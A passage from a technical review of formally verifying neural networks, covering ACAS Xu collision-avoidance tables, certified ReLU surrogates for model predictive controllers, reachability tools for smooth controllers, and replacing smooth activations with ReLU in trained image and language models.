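Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and conclude that both would fit on current flight computers, some of which have 512 MB of memory. However, HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the full system, so a fairer comparison is with a plain list that records the correct advisory at each point in one byte (last row of the table). This list would hold exactly the same decisions in less space than either safety net. The VCAS safety net is especially large because each of its roughly 800,000 exceptions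 takes up about 280 bytes. The team estimates that a compact format would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte list, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the list to 17.4 MiB.

The networks might have an advantage over a plain list at full scale, because a list grows with every added point and a network need not. Christensen and colleagues calculate that covering the complete operating range of ACAS Xu at a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion points for each part of the problem. But the number of exceptions to the network may grow too, and they warn that a production version would be considerably larger than their demonstration.

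### ReLU, LeakyReLU and GELU on the same task

In the DLR study, Christensen and colleagues also compared piecewise-linear networks directly with smooth ones, which few studies do. They trained networks with ReLU, GELU and LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. They varied the depth from two to seven hidden layers and the width from 25 to 200 units per layer, and trained each combination five times. They then measured the share of grid points that had to go into the safety net.

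ReLU had the lowest median share of exceptions on both HCAS and VCAS. GELU gave no advantage and varied more between training runs. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each gave the best results. Part of the gain came from training networks to learn only which advisory is best, which for small networks cut the median share of exceptions at least tenfold compared with learning all the scores.

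Their explanation is that the table is a step function. The correct advisory is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the boundaries, which ReLU networks may reproduce more easily than smooth networks do. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the outcome and did not test the explanation.

On this task, choosing a network that a complete verifier can handle did not reduce fidelity. The result does not extend to converting a good GELU network that already exists, because Christensen and colleagues trained every network from scratch with its own activation function, and each set of weights had adapted to that function. They also did not need a piecewise-linear network, because an exhaustive check only requires running the network. A GELU network with a longer list of exceptions would have had the same guarantee.

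### Between the grid points, and on the device

The guarantee for HCAS and VCAS covers only grid points. To apply it in flight, the program rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point before it consults the safety net or the network. It therefore returns the advisory for that grid point, and the check does not establish that this advisory suits the actual situation.

HCAS has a grid line every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest grid point can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 48,000 feet, that moves the intruder sideways by about 3,800 feet. Whether this matters depends on how the table that the safety net replaces handles inputs between grid points. Julian et al. and Boniol et al. describe a table that also uses the nearest point, and a safety net with the same rounding would match it at every input. Christensen et al. describe the earlier systems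 as interpolating between points instead, and call their own rounding a deliberate departure.

Rounding also discards a possible benefit of the network. Julian and colleagues argue that their networks sometimes avoided collisions that the table did not, because a continuous function fills the gaps between grid points better than the nearest table entry does. To get that benefit, an engineer must give the network the actual measurements. Checking only the grid points is then no longer enough, but the box-based proofs of 2021 would still apply.

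The exhaustive check has one advantage over a proof about ideal arithmetic: it runs the network with the rounding errors of a real machine. However, Christensen and colleagues report runs only on a desktop workstation, not the target hardware, in 32-bit floating point with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. An avionics processor may round differently, so the network could choose the wrong advisory where two have nearly equal scores, and the safety net would have no entry to correct it.

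They argue that the check also satisfies European aviation guidance on verifying the model in the form that runs. That follows only if someone repeats the check on the device, which would settle replication for every grid point at once. Repeating it there looks practical. At the speed they measured on the workstation's main processor, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points takes about 28 minutes, so a processor 100 times slower would need about two days.

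### Exact compression with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues store the table's decisions without approximation in binary decision diagrams, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests. For the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", a full tree of tests on the three variables needs seven tests, but a diagram that tests y first needs only three. If y is false, the answer is no. Otherwise the diagram tests x, and if x is false it tests z. The diagram is smaller because it skips tests that no longer matter and stores identical branches only once.

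For ACAS Xu, each state is a string of 30 bits, and each previous advisory has its own diagram. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical. Numbering the grid lines so that neighboring values differ in a single bit makes identical parts more common. The size of a diagram also depends heavily on the order of its tests. In one of the five diagrams, a better order reduced the number of tests from 902,180 to 483,638.

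The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each and 11.9 MB in total, compared with 944 MB for each table. Much of the reduction comes from storing only the advisory and not the scores. The networks are even smaller, at about 0.5 MB for each previous advisory, but they do not reproduce the table. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a network and its safety net together take up at least 65 MB, based on a version that held one of the quantities fixed.

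They then generated a C program of about 1.5 million lines from the diagrams and compared its output with every entry in the tables. This kind of program has almost no execution gap because it only follows branches, without rounding sums or comparing nearly equal scores. The only step that can still go wrong numerically is converting measurements to grid positions, which the original table also requires.

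It is also fast. The times below are in microseconds per decision, with the average first and the worst case in parentheses:

| Computer | Table | Network | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 123 (7,964) | 1.6 (3,010) | 0.5 (2,640) |
| BeagleBone Green | Does not fit | 514 (16,358) | 7.4 (5,786) |
| BeagleBone X15 | Does not fit | 72 (5,267) | 2.9 (1,064) |
| RISC-V board | Does not fit | 279 (4,574) | 5.4 (404) |
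| Kria KR260 | Does not fit | 199 (1,400) | 3.1 (188) |

The network timings may be unreliable, because the fastest network run on the desktop reportedly took 9 nanoseconds, which is too short for the 13,000 multiplications that one of these networks requires. Speed is unlikely to determine the choice anyway, since ACAS Xu has a full second for each advisory. Julian and colleagues expect hundreds of evaluations in that second when there are many intruders, but 500 evaluations at the slowest average in the table would take only about a quarter of a second. On a programmable chip (an FPGA), the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds, although it used over 70% of the chip's block memory.

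### When an approximation is still worth running

For a single intruder at a known position, there is little reason to run a network instead of the diagrams. The diagrams fit well within the 120 MB limit and return the table's advisory at every grid point. Any property checked on the diagrams also holds for the table, so no transfer argument is needed.

A diagram that stores only the winning advisory is not enough when the system needs the scores of all the advisories. With several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores from each encounter before it chooses a turn. Even with one intruder, the sensors leave some doubt about its position, so the system averages the scores over several possible states. Boniol and colleagues mention only the problem with several intruders, and estimate that adding scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The DLR safety nets also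 lack scores, because their networks learned only which advisory is best. The networks of Julian and colleagues do produce scores, in under 3 MB, but neither Reluplex's properties nor a safety net for single advisories would guarantee the decision that results from combining those scores.

An approximation also remains useful when the original is too large to store exactly or is not a table. A controller that responds continuously to its measurements has no finite list of decisions to compress unless someone first rounds its inputs, and the resulting list grows quickly with each added input. If rounding is unacceptable, the engineer needs proofs that cover whole regions of inputs, so a piecewise-linear network with a complete verifier again has the advantage.

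## Controllers: substitute a ReLU network or verify the smooth one

Many controllers that respond continuously to their measurements use model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller measures the state of the machine it controls and uses a model to predict the next several steps. It searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective over those steps, usually the squared distance from the target plus the squared control effort, subject to limits on the states and commands. It applies only the first command, then measures again and repeats the search. The search can take too long for a small processor, so engineers train a network to reproduce the commands and run that instead. Because this network approximates an optimization procedure rather than a smooth network, the engineers are free to choose its activation function.

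### Why ReLU networks suit predictive control

In the plant x⁺ = x + u, the command u must lie between −1 and 1. A one-step-ahead controller that minimizes (x + u)² + u² within this limit outputs −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2, −1 when x is above 2, and 1 when x is below −2. This is the function −hardtanh(x/2).

The command is also a piecewise-linear function of the state in larger problems with linear dynamics, linear limits and a quadratic cost. A new piece begins wherever a limit starts or stops affecting the solution. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, note that a ReLU network can therefore represent such a controller exactly. Because a tanh network can only approximate it, engineers have a reason to prefer piecewise-linear networks here even before they consider verification.

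They could also compute all the pieces in advance and store them, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of limits. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite a system with only two states for which the stored solution took up 518 kB and needed 12.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 kB and 1.5 milliseconds for a network. Training rarely finds the exact function, though, so the guarantees of the MPC design have to be proved again for the network.

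### Certifying a network for a power converter

Schwan and colleagues did this for a converter that changes one DC voltage into another. Its state consists of a current and a voltage, and the command is a duty cycle between 0 and 1. The controller has to make 10,000 decisions per second, or one every 100 microseconds. The certification has five steps:

1. Design an MPC controller that tolerates errors in its own command. They used tube MPC, which plans with tightened limits and adds a linear correction to keep the actual state close to the plan. Their version looks 20 steps ahead and tolerates a disturbance of up to 0.1 in the command.
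2. Compute the controller's command at 5,000 states and train a network on the results. The network has two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.
3. Encode the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.
4. Encode the MPC controller in the same program.
5. Find the largest difference between the two commands over all states for which the MPC problem has a solution.

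For step 3, suppose a unit receives an input a that lies between known bounds m < 0 and M > 0. Its output z must satisfy

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Mβ, z ≤ a − m(1 − β)

where β is either 0 or 1. Setting β = 1 forces z = a, and setting β = 0 forces z = 0, so these constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly.

Step 4 uses the conditions that the best solution of such an MPC problem must satisfy. These conditions are linear, except that for each limit, either the solution is exactly at the limit or the limit's multiplier, which measures how strongly the limit affects the solution, is zero. Another 0-1 variable represents each of these choices, so the solver can compare the network with the MPC controller without approximating either one.

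The largest difference was 0.073, which is below the 0.1 that the controller tolerates. The converter under the network's control therefore stays within its current and voltage limits and settles into a small set of states around the target. The theorem of Schwan and colleagues guarantees convergence to the target itself only if the controller switches to the linear correction inside that set. The device would have to implement this switch as well as the network.

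The approximation error still mattered in this case, even though the engineers ran the surrogate. They already had a proof for the original controller and needed a bound on the error to extend that proof to the network. Piecewise linearity let them compute the bound exactly.

The margin of 0.027 must also cover rounding and the real disturbances for which designers normally reserve the tolerance, such as distortion from the converter's switching. The limits on the command itself must be enforced separately, because a command within 0.073 of a permitted one may not be permitted. Schwan and colleagues clip the network's output to between −1 and 1, which still allows a slightly negative duty cycle. Clipping to between 0 and 1 would fix this without weakening the proof, because the MPC command always lies in that range and so clipping cannot move the network's command farther from the MPC command.

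### The network that ran on a microcontroller

Schwan and colleagues also certified a network that approximates an ordinary MPC controller with no built-in tolerance. The network's largest error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the command's range, so they needed a different argument. They used the lowest cost that MPC can achieve from a given state to measure how far that state is from the target. If this cost falls at every step while the network is in control, it is a Lyapunov function, and the converter approaches the target. The solver proved that the cost falls, without needing a bound on the network's error.

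The program is harder to solve because it contains products of variables. It also gives less information about where the guarantee applies. With tube MPC, the guarantee covers every state for which the MPC problem has a solution. Here they could only find inner and outer estimates of the set of safe starting states, and they describe the inner estimate as very conservative.

They ran this second network on hardware. One of its layers is a small optimization problem, which is unusual, but the network as a whole is still piecewise linear. On an inexpensive STM32L476 microcontroller, each decision took between 22.0 and 27.5 microseconds, well within the 100 available. In a single startup test, the converter settled in 2.33 milliseconds and stayed within its limits. Confirming that the microcontroller replicates the verified network would still require comparing their commands over the whole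 operating range.

### How the computation grows

Sosnin and Tsay measured how long certification takes on a linear plant with four states and two commands. They trained 100 deep networks with six layers of ten ReLUs and 100 wide networks with a single layer of 60, then gave the solver an hour for each, on up to 32 processor threads. Even with the most successful method of preparing the problem, the solver found the worst-case error for only 73 of the deep networks and 25 of the wide ones. For networks it could solve with every method, average times ranged from 15 to 21 minutes for the deep design and from 30 to 45 minutes for the wide one.

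They attribute much of this difficulty to the encoded MPC controller rather than the network. Their second experiment left out the MPC controller and used the solver to find how far the state could move in a given direction over four time steps of the plant and network together. The solver finished for all 200 networks when given exact bounds on every unit. Computing those bounds took an average of 19 minutes for a deep network and 7 for a wide one, after which each solve took seconds. With crude bounds, the solver finished for only 76 of the deep networks.

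The times are not directly comparable because the two experiments address different questions. But they suggest that treating the network itself as the controller has a practical benefit, since the solver no longer has to account for the original.

### Why the proof must cover the plant

Whether a single command stays within a limit depends only on the network, but stability and collision avoidance also depend on the plant, because each command changes the state that the network receives next. In the drift example, a close approximation made a stable loop unstable. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) says that a small error also does not, in general, guarantee that the system stays within its limits. The loop with the converter network, however, remained stable despite a fairly large error of 0.24.

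Schwan and colleagues compared the two kinds of proof on a double integrator, which behaves like a mass pushed along a line. They first applied the error thresholds of Fabiani and Goulart. Their larger networks had errors below the 0.1673 needed for convergence to a neighborhood of the target. None had an error below the 0.0010 needed for convergence to the target itself, and the error also varied far too steeply with the state. They then checked directly that the MPC cost decreases, which proved convergence for nearly every design, including some very small networks. The exceptions had one hidden layer of 8 to 12 units, and Schwan and colleagues attribute them to chance in training.

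Both the converter and the double integrator have linear dynamics, so the entire loop is piecewise linear when the controller is, but most machines have nonlinear dynamics. *Verisig* considers approximating the plant with a ReLU network as well, but notes that it is unclear how a property of the approximate plant would relate to the real one. An engineer can avoid this problem for the controller by running the approximation itself, which is impossible for the plant's physics. When the plant is nonlinear, the verifier has to enclose curves anyway, and a piecewise-linear controller no longer guarantees an exact answer. This is the main reason to consider leaving the controller smooth.

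### Verifying the sigmoid controller itself

The method in *Verisig* rests on a property of the sigmoid σ: its slope is σ(1 − σ). Suppose a unit's weighted sum is s, and let y(t) = σ(st). Then

y(0) = 0.5, dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y), y(1) = σ(s)

To evaluate the sigmoid, one can therefore start at 0.5 and follow the differential equation for one unit of artificial time. With s = 2, for example, y rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The equation contains only products and no exponential function. The same approach works for tanh, whose slope is 1 − tanh².

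All the units in a layer evolve together. When the artificial clock reaches 1, their values determine the weighted sums of the next layer, the units return to 0.5, and the clock restarts. A system that combines continuous change with jumps like these is called a hybrid system. A network with L layers of N units becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, and its final value is exactly the network's output.

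Engineers already describe many plants as hybrid systems, so the rewritten network and the plant can be joined into one system, with the plant's clock paused while the network computes. An existing program, Flow*, then encloses every trajectory that starts in a given set of states. Although the rewriting is exact, the enclosure is approximate, so a failed proof does not mean that the controller is unsafe.

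*Verisig* reports two case studies. One is Mountain Car, a standard test for learned controllers in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units and a tanh output. The goal was to prove that it always earns a reward of at least 90, which requires reaching the top without using too much power. The researchers divided the possible starting positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals and proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours of total computing time. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation from −0.6 then earned only 88, so the property was false there.

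The second controller was a tanh network trained to imitate an MPC controller for a quadrotor drone. It had two hidden layers of 20 units and chose among eight combinations of commands. The researchers proved that the drone stays within 0.32 meters of its planned path for 30 steps, close enough to avoid the obstacles. They split the starting positions into 16 boxes. Verifying each box took between 11 and 59 minutes, for a total of about seven and a half hours. As in the converter, a network replaced MPC, but this network was smooth and the researchers did not need to compute its error against the original controller.

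*Verisig* also compares its hybrid-system method with a mixed-integer encoding that uses about 100 line segments per sigmoid, on networks with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 units per layer. The mixed-integer method was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while the hybrid-system method's grew linearly. The encoding needed that many segments only to match the hybrid-system method's precision, so someone who intends to run the surrogate could use far fewer. The experiment covered only the networks, without the plant.

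### What current tools can verify

Tools for smooth controllers have improved considerably since then. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual comparison in which five tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. The table gives the results for controllers with sigmoid or tanh activations. In the first two problems, a swinging arm must bring an oscillating cart into a goal region within 5 seconds. In the others, the controller must keep a rigid body's rotation away from an unsafe set for 3 seconds, bring a quadrotor to its target altitude within 5 seconds, or keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit for 40 seconds.

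| Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart: 3 layers of 20, sigmoid | 6.0 s | 5.3 s | 0.5 s | 118 s | 0.02 s |
| Cart: 3 layers of 20, tanh output | 3.2 s | 7.5 s | 0.4 s | 64 s | 0.02 s |
| Rotation: 3 layers of 64, sigmoid | 3.4 s | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | No proof | Unclear |
| Quadrotor: 3 layers of 64, sigmoid | 30 s | 3,485 s | No proof | No proof | Not reported |
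| Docking: 2 layers of 256, tanh | No proof | Not reported | No proof | No proof | Not reported |

The immrax times are not comparable with the others because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the other four tools assume that it holds each command until the next time step. On a pendulum problem, this difference changed the result from a proof to a counterexample. For the rotation problem, the summary table for immrax lists a violation, but the accompanying text describes a proof.

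The second cart controller may not be fully smooth either. The problem description gives it sigmoid hidden layers, but the developers of three tools describe it as a ReLU network with a tanh output.

Even so, four tools verified the sigmoid cart controller under the standard assumptions, three of them in seconds. Although the quadrotor has twelve state variables, CORA needed only 30 seconds to verify it. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could not prove the property for the full set of starting states but succeeded when each starting range was 100 times narrower.

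ReLU controllers were not consistently easier to verify. JuliaReach needed 232 seconds for a ReLU controller of the same cart, compared with half a second for the sigmoid one. The ReLU problem covered 20 seconds of the cart's motion instead of 5 and began from a larger set of states, so the activation function may explain little of the difference. Still, the result shows that a piecewise-linear controller can be slow to verify.

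The training method mattered more in a navigation problem with two controllers of identical design, both with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 423 seconds and the robust one in 2. JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the robust one.

No tool verified the docking controller for the full range of starting velocities. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit in the property, which is nonlinear because it depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA computed a set of possible states that grew too large to be useful, although simulations looked stable. JuliaReach verified the controller in 4 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

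### When substitution provides a proof that direct verification cannot

A ReLU network as large as the docking controller would probably be too hard to verify over the whole maneuver. The controller has 512 hidden units and makes 40 decisions, so following the maneuver would involve 20,480 units. The four-step problems of Sosnin and Tsay contained 240, and exact bounds for the deep networks already took 19 minutes. Substitution is still appealing because the spacecraft's motion is linear and every direct attempt failed. A much smaller surrogate might work, but it would need to dock well enough.

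Substitution is more likely to work when a proof about one time step implies the property for all later steps. In the converter proofs, the solver checked a single decision by the network, and the result holds for every starting state in the region and for unlimited time. The proofs in the table cover only 3 to 5 seconds. Each converter proof needed a linear plant, a small piecewise-linear network and an MPC design that supplied either a known tolerance or a decreasing cost.

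Smooth networks can also have guarantees with no time limit, even for nonlinear plants. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, design an MPC controller that tolerates a command error of ε, then train a smooth network to stay within it. Let ε₀ be the network's largest error on the training data, and let L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply the commands of the MPC controller and the network can change with the state. The error is below ε at any state that has a training point within a distance of

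(ε − ε₀) / (L₁ + L₂)

The two commands cannot drift apart by more than ε − ε₀ over that distance.

This method needs a lot of data. If ε is 0.1, ε₀ is 0.05 and the two steepness constants add up to 10, every state must have a training point within 0.005. For four states that each range from 0 to 1, with distance measured as the largest difference in any one state, this takes a grid of 100 points per state, or 100 million solved MPC problems. Some of the methods Alsmeier and colleagues suggest for finding the MPC controller's steepness, such as finite differences, only estimate it. The nearby training point must also lie in a region where the MPC command has no jump, and they choose the spacing partly by trial and error. They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with four states. A mixed-integer solver avoids these conditions by computing the error exactly, as long as the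 problem is piecewise linear and small enough.

If the controller is already a ReLU network that chooses among a few actions, the engineer can keep running it and verify an equivalent decision tree. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, converting the network into a tree that makes the same choice for every input. In exact arithmetic, whatever they prove about the tree's choices also holds for the network. Verification was up to 21 times faster on a version of Mountain Car and twice as fast on a pole-balancing task.

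None of these studies takes a smooth controller that direct tools failed to verify, replaces its activations with line segments and then obtains a proof. The evidence for substitution comes from ReLU networks trained to imitate MPC. The 2025 results suggest that it is sensible to try verifying a smooth controller of modest size directly first, since this may take only seconds and leaves the tested controller unchanged. If that fails and the plant is linear, a small ReLU replacement can provide an exact proof that holds for all time. If the plant is nonlinear, its nonlinearity remains after the controller is replaced, and the navigation results suggest that retraining the network to be easier to verify is more likely to help.

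## Replacing smooth activations in trained image and language models

Although none of the controller studies replaced the activations of a trained network, engineers routinely do so to make large networks run faster. Line segments take less computation to evaluate than exponentials, and ReLU outputs exactly 0 for every negative input, so a program can skip multiplying by those zeros. The engineers measure how much accuracy the networks lose, but they prove nothing about the resulting networks.

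Engineers can give a network a simpler activation in three ways. They can replace the activation function and keep every weight, or replace it and then train the network further so that the weights adapt. They can also train with ReLU from the start, in which case there is no smooth network to approximate.

### Keeping the weights

*Flex-SFU* (Reggiani, Andri and Cavigelli, 2023) replaced the activation functions in more than 600 image classifiers with line segments. An optimizer chose the breakpoints, where neighboring segments meet, to minimize the mean squared error. The team did not retrain any network, and compared accuracy before and after the replacement on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

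| Breakpoints per activation | Networks losing less than 0.1 points | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 25.95 | 87.00 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.87 | 77.58 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.26 | 25.79 |
| 32 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With four breakpoints, about half the networks were almost unaffected, while 42% lost more than 2 points and at least one stopped working. These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because many image classifiers already use ReLU, which line segments reproduce exactly. The most sensitive networks used SiLU, also called swish, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z.

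A nearly lossless swap therefore took 32 breakpoints, or 33 pieces per activation, compared with two for ReLU. A chip can handle this easily because it only has to look up the right segment, but a complete verifier has more cases to search.

Chip designers also have no reason to use only linear pieces. *Uni-SFU* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixes constant, linear, quadratic and cubic pieces. Its example for SiLU has 11 pieces, five of them curved. Accuracy fell by at most 1.02% across more than 700 networks, but a verifier for piecewise-linear networks could not handle the resulting networks exactly.

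The same problem affects a popular substitute in image models for phones. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) replaces the sigmoid with hard-sigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and (z + 3)/6 in between. This function is piecewise linear. Swish then becomes hard-swish, which is z times the hard-sigmoid of z. Between −3 and 3 it equals

(z² + 3z)/6

which is a parabola, so a network with hard-swish is piecewise quadratic. The MobileNetV3 developers found no discernible difference in accuracy between the hard and smooth versions, even though hard-swish differs from swish by 0.14 at z = 3. To obtain a piecewise-linear network, an engineer would have to approximate hard-swish in turn. Reggiani and colleagues found it the second most sensitive function, and some networks needed 32 breakpoints to keep the loss below 0.15 points.

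### Swapping and then training further

Two linear pieces may be enough if the weights can adapt. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) substituted ReLU for GELU in Falcon 7B and for SiLU in Llama 7B, two language models of about 7 billion weights each. They then trained the models on another 30 billion tokens (word fragments), about 3% of Llama's original training. The average score on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama.

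Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that part of this loss came from the additional training rather than from ReLU, and they expect further training to close the gap. Separating the two effects would require training the unmodified models on the same 30 billion tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where Falcon scored 27.9% after training with ReLU and 27.7% with GELU. But guessing would score 25%, so this test could hardly have detected a difference.

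Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, trained for longer and reported a gain. They converted Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-47B to a ReLU variant using 150 billion tokens, then trained them on instructions and mathematics problems. The average over six tests rose from 61.57 to 63.65 for Mistral and from 69.34 to 71.76 for Mixtral. However, the new data included a lot of mathematics, and both models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems rose by about ten points. Their scores on a test of truthfulness also rose. On the other four tests, the average fell by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Mixtral. The new data probably produced the gain, and the substitution may have lowered scores slightly.

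More recent work prepares models for the swap during their original training. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights using either SiLU or ReLU, picked at random, whenever an activation's input was negative. They then used ReLU alone for the last 5% of training. The 3-billion model needed this final stage to run well with ReLU, even though its earlier training had included ReLU. Its loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 2.753 with ReLU before the final stage and 1.994 after it. A model trained and run with SiLU had a loss of 1.974.

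Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, converted three image classifiers from GELU to ReLU with a single extra pass through the training data. Accuracy went from 51.49% to 51.55% for a fully connected network, from 94.03% to 93.05% for a ResNet (a common convolutional design), and from 70.30% to 70.15% for MaxViT-Tiny, which includes attention. They attribute the small losses to a drift during training that makes most inputs to the activations negative. GELU already maps many of these inputs to values close to 0, so replacing it with ReLU, which maps them to exactly 0, changes little.

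### Changed decisions at equal accuracy

Suppose the original network answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The surrogate gets 30 of those wrong but corrects 30 of the original's mistakes. Both networks score 70%, but at least 60 answers have changed, and more if some wrong answers became different wrong answers.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied language models compressed by methods such as quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits. Some answers changed from right to wrong and a similar proportion changed from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. The paper calls these changes flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) also counts flips against the uncompressed model and treats accuracy as the weaker signal.

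The published accuracy scores for the ResNet conversion show only that between 0.98% and 12.9% of the network's decisions changed. Accuracy fell by 0.98 percentage points, so at least 0.98% of the decisions must have changed. The figure would be 12.9% if the two networks made their mistakes on entirely different images.

The results above for ReLU conversions give accuracy but not how many predictions changed. *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) reports that number for a different replacement. In its ImageNet test, replacing GELU with a sigmoid-based formula and computing the exponential with a fast approximation changed the predicted label for 4.96% of the images. The sigmoid formula alone stays within about 0.02 of GELU, similar to the error of the coarse tanh surrogate, though the fast exponential adds to this. The test shows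 that a replacement that looks minor on a graph can change about 5% of predictions, but it is only a rough guide to what line segments would do because the replacement was not piecewise linear.

Further training makes flips harder to interpret because it changes decisions even when the activation stays the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers study this effect separately under the name churn. A fair test would train the original network for the same extra time on the same data, then count how many more decisions change when the activation changes too. Rounding may also cause some flips, so *Sirius-Tiamat* reruns the uncompressed model with inputs grouped and ordered differently to see how many answers rounding alone can change.

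Counting flips, the inputs on which the two networks give different answers, is a way to judge how far tests of the original still apply to the surrogate. It takes only one run of each network on the same inputs and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### A transformer with ReLU is still not piecewise linear

The language models above are transformers, so replacing their activation functions doesn't make the whole network piecewise linear. *NLI* (2026) counts four nonlinear operations in a typical transformer block: one activation function, one softmax and two normalizations. Swapping SiLU for ReLU makes only the activation function piecewise linear. The softmax remains, as do the normalizations, which divide by the root mean square of their inputs.

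Attention is the step in which each token collects information from the others. Take two tokens, each a single number, a and b, and set all the weights to 1. To update the first token, attention computes a score for each token by multiplying it by a, which gives a² and ab. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average

(e^(a²) a + e^(ab) b) / (e^(a²) + e^(ab))

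This expression contains products of inputs, exponentials and a division. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) shows that some image models can do without the exponentials, by applying ReLU to the scores and dividing by the number of tokens. In the example, when a and b are both positive, the output becomes

(a³ + ab²) / 2

The curve is now a cubic, but it is still a curve.

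The feed-forward layers often multiply inputs too. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design in current language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. It applies SiLU to one weighted sum of the layer's inputs and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. If ReLU replaces SiLU and both sums equal x, the product is x² for positive x, which is not piecewise linear. Llama after the 2023 conversion, the Turbo Sparse models and the stochastic models all have gated layers of this kind. Only Falcon's feed-forward layers became piecewise linear after the swap, because they have no gate.

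Removing the exponentials could still help in principle. Tarski proved that a procedure can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and order. This covers a transformer with ReLU in place of both softmax and SiLU, since square roots and divisions can be rewritten as products. But the known procedures are far too slow for networks of this size. In practice a verifier has to bound the products with curves or lines, as it would for a smooth network, and may finish without an answer. Running the surrogate then no longer guarantees an exact proof, which was the reason for using it.

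The language-model results are therefore evidence about how much substitution degrades performance, but a complete verifier could not handle the converted language models. Of the networks converted in 2026, the fully connected network and the ResNet do become piecewise linear, because their other operations are linear after training.

### Training with ReLU from the start

Anyone willing to run a piecewise-linear network could train one from the start instead of building a surrogate for a smooth network. They would then have only one network to test and wouldn't need to bound an approximation error or count flips. On the collision tables, ReLU networks trained this way matched the correct advisories slightly better than GELU networks did.

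On larger tasks the evidence is mixed. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion weights from scratch with each activation and found very similar performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) compared gated models of 1.5 billion weights and found average accuracies of 46.4% with ReLU and 47.1% with SiLU. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a larger gap in small transformers, where ReLU was about 10% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

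Some of the best results also depend on a gate, which a piecewise-linear network cannot have. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), models of about 1.3 billion weights averaged 50.53% with SwiGLU, 50.36% with a ReLU gate and 48.85% with ReLU and no gate. Most of the gap between SwiGLU and ungated ReLU therefore comes from the gate rather than from smoothness. However, Cetin and colleagues found no meaningful difference between gated and ungated ReLU models.

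It is also unclear whether the gap disappears in larger models, as Mirzadeh and colleagues expected. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU, the function used in the Nemotron-3 architecture, in models with 4 to 30 billion weights. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size and reached 1% of the training loss. This is indirect evidence about ReLU, because squared ReLU is piecewise quadratic rather than piecewise linear.

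A common explanation for the gap is that ReLU is flat for negative inputs. A unit that receives only negative inputs gets no signal about how to change its weights and may stop learning permanently. Leaky ReLU avoids this and is still piecewise linear, but Lomeli and colleagues say that such variants remain inferior to SiLU. If the gap comes from training rather than from what a ReLU network can compute, starting with a smooth activation and switching to ReLU later should help. Two of the studies allow a direct comparison. The figures are accuracies for the image classifiers and averages over 12 benchmarks for the language models.

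| Network | Smooth throughout | Switched to ReLU late | ReLU from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
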